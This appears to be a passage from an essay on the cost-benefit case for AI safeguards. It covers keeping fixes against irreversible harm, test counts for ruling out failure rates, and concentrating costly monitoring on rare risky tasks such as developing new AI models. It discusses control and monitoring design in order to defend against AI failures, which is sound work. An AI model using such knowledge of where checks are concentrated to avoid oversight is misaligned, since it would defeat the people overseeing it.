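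The case for keeping a fix is even stronger when the harm it might prevent is irreversible, because a developer can remove an unnecessary safeguard later but can't undo the harm. If a failure would do 10,000 times as much damage as an unneeded fix, the break-even probability of failure is about 1 in 10,000. Ruling out a failure rate that high takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. These are good reasons to keep a fix even if it does substantial damage when unneeded, but they don't justify one that gives little protection.

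A company that pays for expensive permanent safeguards may lose customers to one that doesn't. This drawback is much smaller if the company reserves those safeguards for the few tasks that could lead to a catastrophe, such as developing new AI models. If all tasks cost the same to begin with, making 0.1% of them 100 times as expensive raises the total cost by only about 10%. The company could spend the extra money on closer monitoring or on a slower model that it has checked more thoroughly.

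This depends on finding the right tasks. If the selection process also flags 1% of ordinary tasks by mistake, the total overhead more than doubles, and any dangerous task it misses gets only the ordinary safeguards. Companies can make selection easier by restricting dangerous actions to a small part of the system, much as banks let only a few employees move large sums. They can then apply the resource-intensive checks to everything that passes through that part, without a detector to classify each task.
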